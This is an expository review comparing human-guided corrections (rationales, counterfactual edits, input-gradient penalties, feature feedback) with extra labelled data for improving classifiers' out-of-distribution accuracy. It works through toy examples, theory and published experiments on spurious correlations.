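# Human-guided corrections versus extra training data for out-of-distribution generalization

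## What is being compared and what makes a comparison fair

A text classifier learns to sort documents, such as film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, from examples that people have labelled. It picks up whatever patterns separate the labels in those examples, including patterns that don't hold in other documents. People can try to improve its accuracy on unfamiliar documents in two ways. They can add corrections, meaning any input beyond a label that indicates which parts of a document should or should not decide the answer, or they can add plain data, meaning more labelled documents without corrections. The question is which improves that accuracy more for the same human effort, and the answer depends a good deal on how the experimenter sets up the comparison.

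The idea goes back to Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko's *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007). They highlighted the phrases in film reviews that justified each label, and using these highlights raised a classifier's accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. They hypothesized that highlighting is sometimes a better use of an annotator's time than labelling more reviews. Their test reviews came from the same collection as their training reviews, so they did not test performance on unfamiliar documents.

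### One review and its remedies

Here is an invented review: "Spielberg directs, the cast is famous and the photography is handsome, but the film is dreadful." Suppose a classifier was trained on 1,000 reviews from one website, and nine of the ten that mention Spielberg are favourable. It may well label this unfavourable review as favourable because of his name.

Real classifiers do something similar. Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, fitted a simple word-counting model to sentences from film reviews and found that the word "spielberg" pushed it strongly towards a positive label. The surname of the martial-arts film actor Steven Seagal pushed it towards a negative label more strongly than the word "failure" did.

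"Dreadful" is a causal feature of the review because its relation to the label holds wherever the review comes from. The director's name is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, put the distinction in terms of intervention, asking whether the label would still apply if someone changed only that feature. If someone replaced Spielberg with another director, the review would still be unfavourable. People seem to find this judgement fairly easy for single words, and two annotators working for Wang and Culotta reached 96% raw agreement on it.

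A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as rules that do well on standard benchmarks and fail under more demanding conditions. A spurious feature in a dataset leads to a shortcut only if the trained model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested for this reliance by editing suspected cues out of sentences and measuring whether the model's prediction changed. They used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction label were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Neither of the two models they tested, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on this pattern, so a correction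 aimed at it would have had nothing to fix.

One option for the Spielberg review is a rationale, in which the annotator highlights "dreadful" and "checked my watch four times" as the evidence for the label. The name stays unmarked, but unmarked text is not necessarily irrelevant, because Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything and let them skim plot summaries.

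Someone who already suspects that the model relies on the name "Spielberg" can add a training penalty that grows as the prediction becomes more sensitive to that word. This is a right-for-the-right-reasons loss, one form of explanation regularization, which adds a training term that pushes the features a model uses towards those a person marked. A single decision covers every review that mentions Spielberg, but it doesn't address Seagal or any shortcut that nobody has noticed.

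A counterfactual edit changes the review just enough to reverse its label. The ending becomes "and the film is wonderful. I never once checked my watch", and everything before it stays the same. Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) consists of the original reviews and these edited copies. If an editor edits all ten reviews that mention Spielberg, the favourable count goes from nine out of ten to ten out of twenty, and the name no longer predicts the label. An editor who picks reviews at random will reach one of those ten only once in a hundred edits, though the other ninety-nine will weaken other correlations.

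An annotator could also write a reason, such as "a famous director is no evidence that the film is good", but only a model that can learn from free text can use it.

If the extra training data were a hundred more labelled reviews from the same website, about one of them would mention Spielberg, probably favourably.

### More data from where?

That last figure assumes that the new reviews come from the same website as the old ones. Another thousand from that site would bring the count to about eighteen favourable mentions out of twenty, which is stronger evidence for the same wrong rule. A thousand reviews from a site whose users are evenly split on Spielberg would bring it to fourteen out of twenty, and adding more sites like that would move the share closer to half.

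Same-source data still has some value here because it contains more counterexamples (two unfavourable mentions instead of one) and exposes the classifier to more words like "dreadful". But the correlation stays as strong as before, whereas data from a new source can break it. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) describes the practitioner's choice, after detecting a spurious word, as one between collecting data from other sources and masking the word.

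Experiments do not always include data from a new source in the extra-data condition. *ER-TEST* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compared rationales with extra labels at equal annotation time, but drew the extra labelled examples from the same film-review collection as the original training set. Any advantage it found for rationales is therefore over labels from the same source, and might not hold against labels from a new one.

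### Tests on other distributions

Data are in distribution when they come from the same source or process as the training data, and out of distribution (OOD) otherwise. Researchers usually test a classifier on examples held back from the original collection, so the test is in distribution. On the imaginary website, held-back reviews that mention Spielberg would also tend to be favourable, so relying on the shortcut would raise the classifier's score. Wang and Culotta therefore did not expect removing spurious words to improve accuracy on a random sample.

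The simplest OOD test is a dataset from an unseen domain. Joshi and colleagues trained on short film reviews and tested on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and long film reviews. This resembles how classifiers are used in practice. But vocabulary, length and subject change at once, so one cannot tell from a better score which shortcut, if any, the model has stopped using.

Contrast sets stay much closer to the original data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took test examples from ten datasets and had experts alter them slightly, usually so that the correct label changed. In one film review, for example, the experts changed a failure to create "any meaningful connection with the audience" into a deep connection. The strictest score, contrast consistency, counts a set as correct only if the model gets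 every example in it right. Models performed up to 25% worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests. Gardner and colleagues note that a contrast set can expose a failure but cannot confirm that a model has learned the task, since nobody can write every possible variation.

Testing on contrast sets may also favor models trained on counterfactual edits, because a contrast set looks very much like a batch of such edits and the models have already practiced the format. In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) trained question-answering models on edits by crowd workers. They partly addressed this problem by testing on edits written by experts and on unedited questions from another dataset.

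Other tests target a known shortcut. The experimenter can reverse it, for example by collecting reviews that mention Spielberg mostly in complaints, so that a classifier relying on his name does worse than guessing. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark of 152,064 generated images, does this with pictures of animals by swapping their backgrounds between training and test. HANS tests whether models trained on sentence pairs like MNLI's take shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other.

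Worst-group accuracy can be measured without a reversed dataset. The experimenter sorts the test examples by label and by spurious feature, scores each group separately and reports the lowest score. In the film example, the group of interest is unfavourable reviews that mention Spielberg. The examples may all come from the original source, in which case the test changes their mix but not their origin. Worst-group accuracy can be far below average accuracy. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. The model's accuracy averaged 92.6% but was only 59.0% on the worst of 16 groups, which they defined by label and by the demographic identity a comment mentions.

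However, someone has to choose the groups that a benchmark compares. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of work on spurious correlations, points out that these benchmarks cover only a few known correlations, and that a model may start relying on others as it stops relying on the ones tested. It also reports that methods that raise worst-group accuracy tend to lower average accuracy.

A gain on one of these tests may not carry over to another. A penalty on "Spielberg" should help on the reversed reviews and on the worst group, but it should have almost no effect on restaurant reviews, which don't mention him.

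In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OPT 30B, a 2022 language model, on a small set of sentence pairs and tested it on seven other datasets. The same checkpoints scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers also tracked whether scores on two OOD tests rose and fell together during training, after controlling for in-distribution accuracy. The same two tests could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another.

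Rankings of methods also change between benchmarks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found from published results on image benchmarks that the best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, the method that improved BERT most on HANS, by 12.6 points, reached only 64.7% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, compared with 71.8% for a rival method. A claim that corrections beat plain data is therefore incomplete without the name of the test.

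### Making the two sides equal

It also has to name the exchange rate. How much plain data should a hundred corrections have to beat?

Many experiments add corrections to one side of the comparison without matching the human effort on the other. For example, in *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same labelled reviews with and without highlights. An experiment like this can show that highlights help, but not that they were the best use of the annotators' time, because the data without highlights took less human work to produce.

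One way to compare the two methods is to use the same number of examples for each, such as 1,000 edited reviews and 1,000 new ones. This works well for counterfactual edits, because each edit produces a training example, but poorly for rationales, because highlighting part of an existing review doesn't add one. It also ignores that editing a review takes longer than labeling one. Workers in Kaushik and colleagues' pilot studies needed about five minutes per edited review.

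Comparing the two approaches at equal human time removes that distortion, but the result then depends on whether the team already has labelled reviews. If it has none, annotators have to read each review to label it anyway, and most of the annotators Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long to label and highlight as to label alone. If the team already has labelled reviews, it spends time only on the highlighting, though somebody must read each review again.

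Comparing edits and new examples at equal spending accounts for expenses that a comparison at equal time omits, such as specialists' wages or the price of the documents. Khashabi and colleagues varied the cost of an edit relative to a new example and found that edits were the better value when they cost less than about 60% as much. Their new examples were questions that somebody had to write from scratch. Film reviews already exist and take little time to label, so editing one can easily cost more than labeling a new one.

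An invented example shows how much the result can depend on the basis of comparison. A team pays its workers $12 an hour. Editing a review it already owns takes four minutes and costs $0.80. Labelling a new review takes one minute and costs $0.20, plus $1.40 to the publisher for the text, for a total of $1.60. Suppose that 100 edits raise accuracy on an OOD test by 4 points, and that 50, 100 and 400 new reviews raise it by 1, 2 and 5 points respectively.

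| Held equal | Corrections | Plain data | Gain in points (corrections / plain data) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 edits | none added | 4 / 0 | Corrections |
| Number of examples | 100 edits | 100 reviews | 4 / 2 | Corrections |
| Human time (400 minutes) | 100 edits | 400 reviews | 4 / 5 | Plain data |
| Money ($80) | 100 edits | 50 reviews | 4 / 1 | Corrections |

Every row uses the same edits, reviews and test. If the publisher waives its fee, $80 pays for 400 labelled reviews, and plain data also gives the larger gain for the same money. The source of the reviews matters just as much. The gains above are for reviews from the original website. If 100 reviews from several other websites raised accuracy by 6 points, plain data would give the larger gain even with equal numbers of edits and reviews.

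## What theory says a correction can teach

A classifier with two features shows how a correction can do what extra data from the same source cannot. The label y is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and both are equally common. The causal feature measures the tone of words like "dreadful" and equals y plus noise of variance 1. The spurious feature represents the director's fame and equals y plus noise of variance 0.25, so it predicts the label better than tone does in the training data.

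A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and predicts a favourable review if the total is positive. Least squares gives the weights for which this total is closest to y on average. Here each weight is inversely proportional to the feature's noise variance, so the causal feature gets 1 and the spurious feature gets 4. For a favourable review, the total has a mean of 1 + 4 = 5 and a variance of 1 + 16 × 0.25 = 5. The mean is therefore 2.24 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier correctly labels about 99% of reviews from the same source.

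Suppose the spurious feature reverses in the test data, so that it equals −y plus the same noise. The total for a favourable review now averages 1 − 4 = −3, and accuracy falls to about 9%.

Unlimited data from the original source would leave that figure at 9%, because the weights depend only on how the features vary with each other and with the label. More reviews would just make the estimates of those quantities more precise.

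After a correction removes the spurious feature, the classifier relies on tone alone. Its total averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1, which gives 84% accuracy on both tests. That is 75 points higher than before on the reversed test and 15 points lower on the original one.

Real datasets usually contain some exceptions, such as an unfavourable review that mentions Spielberg. If the spurious feature points the wrong way in one training example in ten, plain data alone raises the reversed-test figure to about 40%. The table gives the results for other shares, all assuming unlimited data.

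| Training examples that break the correlation | Weights (causal : spurious) | Accuracy, correlation intact | Accuracy, correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 4 | 99% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 : 1.31 | 97% | 40% |
| 2 in 10 | 1 : 0.67 | 94% | 62% |
| 3 in 10 | 1 : 0.37 | 91% | 73% |
| 5 in 10 | 1 : 0 | 84% | 84% |

To move down the table, a team has to change the share of exceptions.

### How an edit changes the share

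Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, analysed edits in a linear model of this kind. An ideal edit changes the causal feature to the value it would have under the opposite label and leaves everything else unchanged. For example, if a favourable review has a tone of 1.3 and a director score of 0.8, its edited copy is an unfavourable review with a tone of −0.7 and the same director score, which now predicts the wrong label.

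Every edit therefore produces one example that breaks the correlation. If editors revise a copy of every original, half of the combined data breaks the correlation, so the spurious feature's covariance with the label and its weight are both exactly zero. The editor doesn't need to know that directors are the problem.

This also gives a rough way to compare edits with new data. Suppose a team has 1,000 reviews with no exceptions and wants two in ten to be exceptions. It could add 250 edits, or about 667 reviews from a new source where directors and labels are unrelated. It needs more new reviews because only half of them break the correlation. In this model, edits and new sources both help by raising the share of exceptions, so the choice between them depends on their cost.

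### Causes that editors leave alone

The result depends on the demanding assumption that editors change every causal feature. If there were a second causal feature, such as remarks about boredom, that also equaled y plus noise of variance 1, a classifier that used both causal features and ignored the director would score 92%.

Now suppose editors always swap "dreadful" for "wonderful" and never change the remarks about boredom. In the edited copies, those remarks still match the old label. Their covariance with the label across the combined data is zero, like the director's, and least squares gives them zero weight too. Accuracy is 84%. Joshi and He identified this mechanism and found similar losses in experiments with real edits.

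A penalty on the director's name works differently here because it removes only that feature. The model still learns the weights of the other two from the data, so its accuracy is 92%.

Incomplete edits are better than none in this example, because the uncorrected classifier scores only 21% on the reversed test, but they can hurt when there are more causes. With ten equally informative causes instead of two, the uncorrected classifier would score 95% on that test, since the causes together outweigh the director. If editors changed only one of the ten, the score would fall to 84%.

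Joshi and He proved a general version for a test in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the label. They assumed that the causal and spurious features carry equally strong signals, and measured error as the squared gap from an ideal classifier's output. They state that incomplete edits do worse than no edits when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the causal signal. Their definitions seem to imply a threshold of 50% instead. If a is the share of the causal signal that the edited features carry, the error is 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with them, and the two are equal at a = 1/2. Under either threshold, editors who keep making the same kind of change can leave a model worse off.

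### Adding noise to the evidence

The example so far is the anticausal version, in which the label produces the features, as when a reviewer's opinion determines the words. An annotator who reads a review and then labels it suggests the causal version, in which the words determine the label. *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyzes both versions.

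In Kaushik and colleagues' causal model, a hidden factor, such as genre, influences both features, but the label depends only on the causal one. If the causal feature is measured exactly, least squares gives the spurious feature no weight. If the measurement is noisy, the spurious feature gets some weight because it helps estimate the causal feature's true value. With every coefficient and variance set to 1, the weights on the causal and spurious features are 1 and 0 under exact measurement. Adding measurement noise of variance 1 to the causal feature changes them to 0.6 and 0.2, and they approach 0 and 0.5 as that noise grows. Adding noise to the spurious feature as well shifts weight back to the causal one. Text doesn't literally contain this kind of measurement noise, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of text has a similar effect.

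In the anticausal version, the causal feature predicts the label imperfectly even when it is measured exactly, so the classifier also uses the spurious feature. In both versions, an edit breaks the link between the spurious feature and the label.

Both versions also predict the effects of deliberately corrupting training data. In the two-feature example, raising the causal feature's noise variance from 1 to 4 during training lowers accuracy on clean reviews from 99% to 98% if the correlation holds, and from 9% to 3% if it reverses. Raising the spurious feature's variance from 0.25 to 4 lowers accuracy from 99% to 89% if the correlation holds, but raises it from 9% to 77% if it reverses.

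Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words in the training text with random ones. In one condition they replaced the words that people had edited or highlighted as evidence, and in the other they replaced the rest. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, when they replaced all the words of one kind. The new source is Yelp for the film reviews and MNLI for the sentence pairs. SVM is a linear classifier, and BERT and Longformer are pretrained language models from 2018 and 2020.

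| Training text and model | Evidence replaced: same source | Evidence replaced: new source | Rest replaced: same source | Rest replaced: new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited reviews, SVM | −11 | −28.7 | −10 | +1.5 |
| Edited reviews, BERT | −18.4 | −31.4 | −16.1 | −13.6 |
| Highlighted reviews, SVM | −11 | −16.9 | −17.3 | −14.6 |
| Highlighted reviews, Longformer | −14 | −26.4 | −17.3 | +3.9 |
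| Sentence pairs, BERT | −19.7 | −22.3 | −6.2 | −4.8 |

In every row, corrupting the marked evidence hurt more on the new source than on the old one, and corrupting the unmarked words hurt less. This fits the theory, but corrupting the unmarked words produced an outright gain in only two rows. One likely reason is that the unmarked words include some causes. Kaushik and colleagues also suggest that a spurious association can happen to hold in the new source too.

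When the researchers let an automatic method choose the "evidence", based on a model's attention or its sensitivity to each word, the pattern did not appear. So the human marks seem to pick out something that transfers. The sentence-pair row is weaker support, because they kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, and replacing the evidence often meant replacing most of the text. They call the link between the linear model and real text speculative. The test also has no condition with extra plain data.

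### How many examples a correction can save

The linear results assume unlimited data. When data is limited, a correction can also help by narrowing down the features a learner has to consider, even if none of them is spurious.

*Learning with feature feedback* (Poulis and Dasgupta, 2017) models documents as mixtures of topics, some of which predict a label. An annotator labels each document and picks out a predictive word, and the learner counts how often each topic is picked with each label. If the predictive topics are equally common, the number of documents needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of predictive topics and only logarithmically with the total number of topics. From labels alone, even finding an assignment of labels to topics that fits the data is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. This hardness result concerns computing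 time and does not show that labels contain too little information.

The guarantee requires two assumptions about the annotator. The first is that the annotator does not systematically highlight wrong associations, though occasionally highlighting "Spielberg" is allowed. The second is that the annotator does not systematically avoid any predictive topic. Such avoidance also ruins incomplete edits.

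Poulis and Dasgupta also analysed linear classifiers that penalize large weights less on features a person has marked. Suppose irrelevant words account for 90% of the squared length of a document's feature vector, and the learner penalizes marked features one twentieth as much. Their bound on the gap between training and test error then requires about a seventh as many examples, if the person has marked every relevant feature. But the bound applies only to test data from the same distribution as the training data. They note that the benefit fades as labelled data accumulates, and in their simulations generous feedback did some harm once labels were plentiful.

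In a separate line of work, a person explains the learner's individual mistakes. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, by Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, gives the example of a learner that classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names a feature that distinguishes it from a horse, "lives in water". The feature only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's, not all fish from all mammals.

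If the world divides into m such groups, and any two groups with different labels can be told apart by a single feature, the algorithm makes at most m² mistakes. The learner keeps at most one rule per group, no rule needs more than m conditions, and each mistake either starts a rule or adds a condition to one. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which can be infinite.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, constructed a case in which learning from labels alone is far worse than learning from explanations. There are infinitely many yes/no features, one of which always matches the label. A single explanation reveals which one, so the learner makes one mistake. With labels alone, an adversary can choose examples that force a mistake in every round. The gap is smaller when the number of features is finite.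 With a million features, a learner that predicts by majority vote among the features still consistent with the labels makes at most 19 mistakes.

These mistake bounds hold for examples in any order, including a sudden shift to a new source, as long as the teacher's groups and features remain valid. However, they assume that the teacher keeps correcting the learner throughout, so they limit the number of mistakes made while adapting to new data, which is different from the accuracy of a finished classifier that no longer receives corrections.

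The closest result for counterfactual augmentation comes from *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023). Its example is a classifier that diagnoses patients from clinical notes and picks up the writing style of particular caregivers. The remedy is to rewrite each note as every other caregiver would have written it, keeping the diagnosis fixed. This is the opposite of the film edits, because it changes the spurious feature and preserves the label.

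They bound the error on data in which caregiver and diagnosis are unrelated. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no more than the sum of four terms:

- the error on the augmented training set
- √(log(1/δ)/N), where N is the number of original notes
- the average distance between the distributions of the rewritten notes and of the notes each caregiver would really have written
- a term that vanishes as the rewriting becomes accurate

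With δ = 0.05, the second term is 5.5 percentage points for 1,000 notes and about half a point for 100,000. The third term does not shrink with more notes, so poor rewriting sets a limit that extra data can't overcome.

Feder and colleagues compared this with reweighting, which uses no new data and gives more weight to the examples that break the correlation. In a balanced problem with two labels and two caregivers, if one example in a hundred breaks the correlation, each exception needs a weight of 50. Ten notes in a set of 1,000 then carry half the total weight. The bound for reweighting is therefore looser, by a factor that grows with the strength of the correlation. The analysis compares two upper bounds, and it leaves out the cost of rewriting and the option of collecting notes from another hospital.

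### When the person is wrong

In the two-feature example, if the annotator mistakes the director for the evidence and removes tone, the classifier scores 98% on reviews from the same source but 2% on the reversed test. With the right correction, it scores 84% on both. A team that chose between the two corrections by testing on held-out reviews from the same source, as is usual, would therefore pick the wrong one.

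Editors can also change too much. An editor who replaces Spielberg with an unknown director while rewriting the verdict produces another typical review from the original source. If half of the edits do this, accuracy on the reversed test falls from 84% to 69%, and if all of them do, it returns to 9%.

Work on the theory of explained mistakes has quantified the effect of such errors. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) allows for up to k answers from the teacher that don't fit the groups. Treating those answers as correct and adding groups for them can fail badly, since one exception can turn a single group into more groups than there are features. The paper's algorithm instead discards suspect rules. For ten groups and five wrong answers, it guarantees at most 915 mistakes if the wrong answers may all name the same feature. *Improved Robust Algorithms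 for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) lowers the limit to m(m − 1) + mk, where m is the number of groups. That is 140 mistakes in the same case and 90 with a perfect teacher.

Each wrong answer can thus cause as many mistakes as there are groups. Bar Oz and colleagues showed that something similar holds more widely. If a problem can be learned with at most d mistakes from a perfect teacher, it can be learned with at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes when the teacher gives k wrong answers. For some problems, no algorithm can do much better. In ordinary learning from labels, each wrong label adds roughly one mistake when there are many wrong labels. In the worst case, then, a learner that trusts explanations can make more mistakes because of a wrong explanation than because of a wrong label, though Bar Oz and colleagues note that other problems tolerate errors much better.

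Corrections can also leave a gap when every guess behind them is reasonable. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, imagine a classifier that predicts whether a product review is helpful and should ignore whether the reviewer liked the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward. The rest are sarcastic, and sound positive about products they dislike and neutral about products they like. An editor who sees a positive review assumes the reviewer is straightforward and writes a negative version. Nobody writes the neutral version, so the classifier can still treat a neutral tone as a sign of an unhelpful review. Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing the most likely context (here, that the reviewer is straightforward) can leave this kind of dependence in place, and suggest giving annotators the less likely contexts to work from. They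 don't measure how often real editors make this error.

### When a hidden cause links the features

Corrections are harder to get right when something unrecorded influences both the causal and the spurious features. Feder and colleagues describe a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the readings. Someone imitating this caregiver's style may add false readings to another patient's note, changing the medical evidence along with the style. Their method therefore assumes that the patient's recorded details account for any link between who wrote the note and what each caregiver would have written. This assumption fails if unrecorded severity of illness affects which caregiver a patient sees.

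*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) identifies which changes break such a link. In their model, hidden factors influence both the shape of a handwritten digit and its colours. Setting either the shape or the colours independently of those factors removes the association between shape and colour in the generated images. Cutting and pasting patches of finished images does not, because each patch keeps its original combination of shape and colour. This supports the idea that an editor can change only the cause, without listing every spurious feature.

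Their experiments, which used image generators instead of human editors, show that the benefit depends heavily on how well the edits are made. On digits whose shape, colour and background went together 95% of the time, ordinary training reached 50.1% accuracy on test images without the association. Adding images from a diffusion model that changed only the shape raised accuracy to 73.8%. A GAN, an older type of generator, was meant to make the same change, but adding its images lowered accuracy to 41.0%. The generators also had to learn from the few training images that already broke the association, so even this correction required some data of that kind.

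## Experiments with planted shortcuts

The most controlled way to test a correction is to plant the shortcut it is supposed to remove. A researcher adds a spurious feature to the training examples and records where it is. The researcher then trains one model with a penalty for relying on the feature and another without the penalty, and tests both on examples in which the feature is absent or random. If the correction works, accuracy should return to roughly what the model achieves on data that never contained the feature.

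Most of these experiments use images, because a program can easily add a coloured square to a picture and record which pixels it covers.

### The right-for-the-right-reasons loss

Many of the experiments build on a loss that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed for neural networks. For a single training example it is

L = −log p(correct label) + λ₁ Σⱼ (Aⱼ · ∂/∂xⱼ Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

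The first term is the ordinary label loss. It is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability.

In the mask A, a person sets Aⱼ to 1 for each input j (such as a pixel) that should not affect the answer, and to 0 for the others. If an example has no mask, the second term is zero and the model learns from the label alone, so people can mask as few examples as they like.

The derivative in the second term is the input gradient. It measures how much the log probabilities, summed over all labels k, would change if input j changed slightly. Squaring it removes the sign and penalizes large gradients far more than small ones. Inputs outside the mask add nothing to this term, however much the model relies on them. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant inputs instead, but decided against it because a good model's gradients can be small even for those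 inputs, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

The weight λ₁ balances the penalty against the label loss. The last term is weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps all the model's parameters θ small.

Suppose a classifier has a weight of 1 on a review's tone and 4 on the director's fame, and gives a favourable review a 0.9 probability of being favourable. The label loss is 0.11. With two labels, the gradient for fame is 4 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −3.2, and its square is 10.2. If λ₁ is 0.01, the penalty is about as large as the label loss. Reducing the weight on fame to 1 without changing the probability would cut the penalty by a factor of 16.

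Choosing λ₁ by accuracy on held-back data would favour a model that uses the shortcut, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their tests, a λ₁ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a much larger one lowered accuracy to chance.

### Grey squares and irises

Ross and colleagues' best-known test is Decoy MNIST, which adds a 4 × 4 grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network that scored 96% on ordinary MNIST scored only 55% on this test. Masking the squares and applying the penalty returned it to its ordinary score.

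A second test used 100 records of breast tumours with measurements of iris flowers attached, so that each type of tumour always came with the same kind of iris. The model averaged 92% with the flower measurements present and 81% without them. After training with those measurements masked, it scored almost the same with or without them.

A third experiment varied the number of masks. It used images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels, and either of two rules could perfectly separate the two classes. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without masks, the network always learned the corner rule. To make it learn the other rule, the researchers had to mask the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 masked images were enough when every training batch included some.

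These toy images also allow a rough comparison of masking with extra labelled data. The network reached 95% accuracy from fewer than 100 images when everything except the corners was masked, but needed almost 10,000 with labels alone. However, the test images followed the same rules as the training images, so this gain is in-distribution. A mask that leaves only the four corners also nearly reveals the answer. Masking the corners instead, which pushes the network towards the rule it doesn't find on its own, lowered accuracy until there was enough data.

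Ross and colleagues also proposed a procedure for cases where nobody has made masks. It trains a model, masks the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains another model that has to rely on other inputs. Repeating this produces a few models with different decision rules. The only human work is for an expert to inspect these rules and pick the model whose rule makes sense. On the toy images, the second model learned the other rule, and the third performed at chance because no rule was left. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored ordinary accuracy, although the last models began to use some of the squares again.

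### Six ways to correct an image classifier

In interactive correction, a user sees which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction and marks the parts that should not have. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six such methods, using ready-made masks in place of real users.

Four of the methods penalize reliance on the masked pixels and differ mainly in how they measure it. The 2017 loss uses input gradients. One variant uses Grad-CAM, a coarser map of influential regions, and another uses influence functions, which involve second derivatives. CDEP separates the masked region's contribution to the prediction from that of the rest of the image. The fifth method, HINT, rewards attention to the relevant pixels. The sixth adds counterexamples, which are copies of training images with the masked pixels randomized.

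The table gives accuracy in percent. The first test uses images of digits and the second uses images of clothing, both with squares of random shades. The third uses photographs of skin lesions. The known shortcut in these photographs is a coloured patch beside some lesions, and the researchers removed images with patches from the test set.

| Training method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
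| Labels only, data without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |
| Labels only | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| 2017 loss | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| Grad-CAM variant | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| Influence-function variant | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

The 2017 loss fully reversed the damage from the planted squares without visibly lowering accuracy, and counterexamples reversed nearly all of it. HINT did not help on the clothing images. Rewarding a model for attending to the clothes does not stop it from also using the square.

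These results come from masking every training image. When Friedrich and colleagues masked only a random sample, the 2017 loss needed a few dozen masks to overcome the shortcut, while the counterexample method needed considerably more. This is similar to comparing masks with extra data, because a copy with a randomized square resembles a labelled image from the test distribution, except that it reuses an old digit. In this case, a mask seems to have helped more than an extra example that breaks the correlation.

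The methods also differed in how well they tolerated bad masks. The 2017 loss gained 19.6 points on the digits with masks over only the top half of each square, and 19.9 with full masks. Counterexamples gained 6.7 points with the half masks and 20 with full ones, because the unmasked half of the square still revealed the label. CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits from masks in the wrong place, which should have no effect, and 18.2 from correct ones. Its improvement on that test therefore depended little on what the masks marked.

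No method improved accuracy on the skin lesions, the only data with a natural shortcut, but the explanations did change. Grad-CAM highlighted 35% of the patch area before correction, 27% after training with the 2017 loss and 1% after training with the variant that penalizes Grad-CAM maps directly. The researchers also inspected the maps of a model corrected with the 2017 loss and found that it relied on the dark corners of some photographs, a likely shortcut that nobody had masked.

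Users can correct a model without drawing masks. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) describes a system that shows a user an image next to a generated variant, and the user only decides whether to add the variant to the training data. To separate the value of human judgement from that of the extra images, the experiments include a "random teacher" that makes this decision by chance.

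### Gradients that are small only at the training points

The 2017 loss measures sensitivity only at the training examples. Suppose a spurious feature s is always −1 or +1 in training, and the model's output depends on it as (3s − s³)/2. The slope is zero at both values, so the loss adds no penalty. Yet changing s from −1 to +1 moves the output from −1 to +1, because the slope rises to 1.5 in between.

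Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalize the largest gradient within a set distance of each example when only the masked inputs change. Finding that maximum exactly is impractical for large networks, so they tried three approximations. The first samples random changes and keeps the one that produces the largest gradient. The second searches step by step for a change that makes the gradient large. The third calculates an upper bound on the gradient, which is safer but overestimates the maximum.

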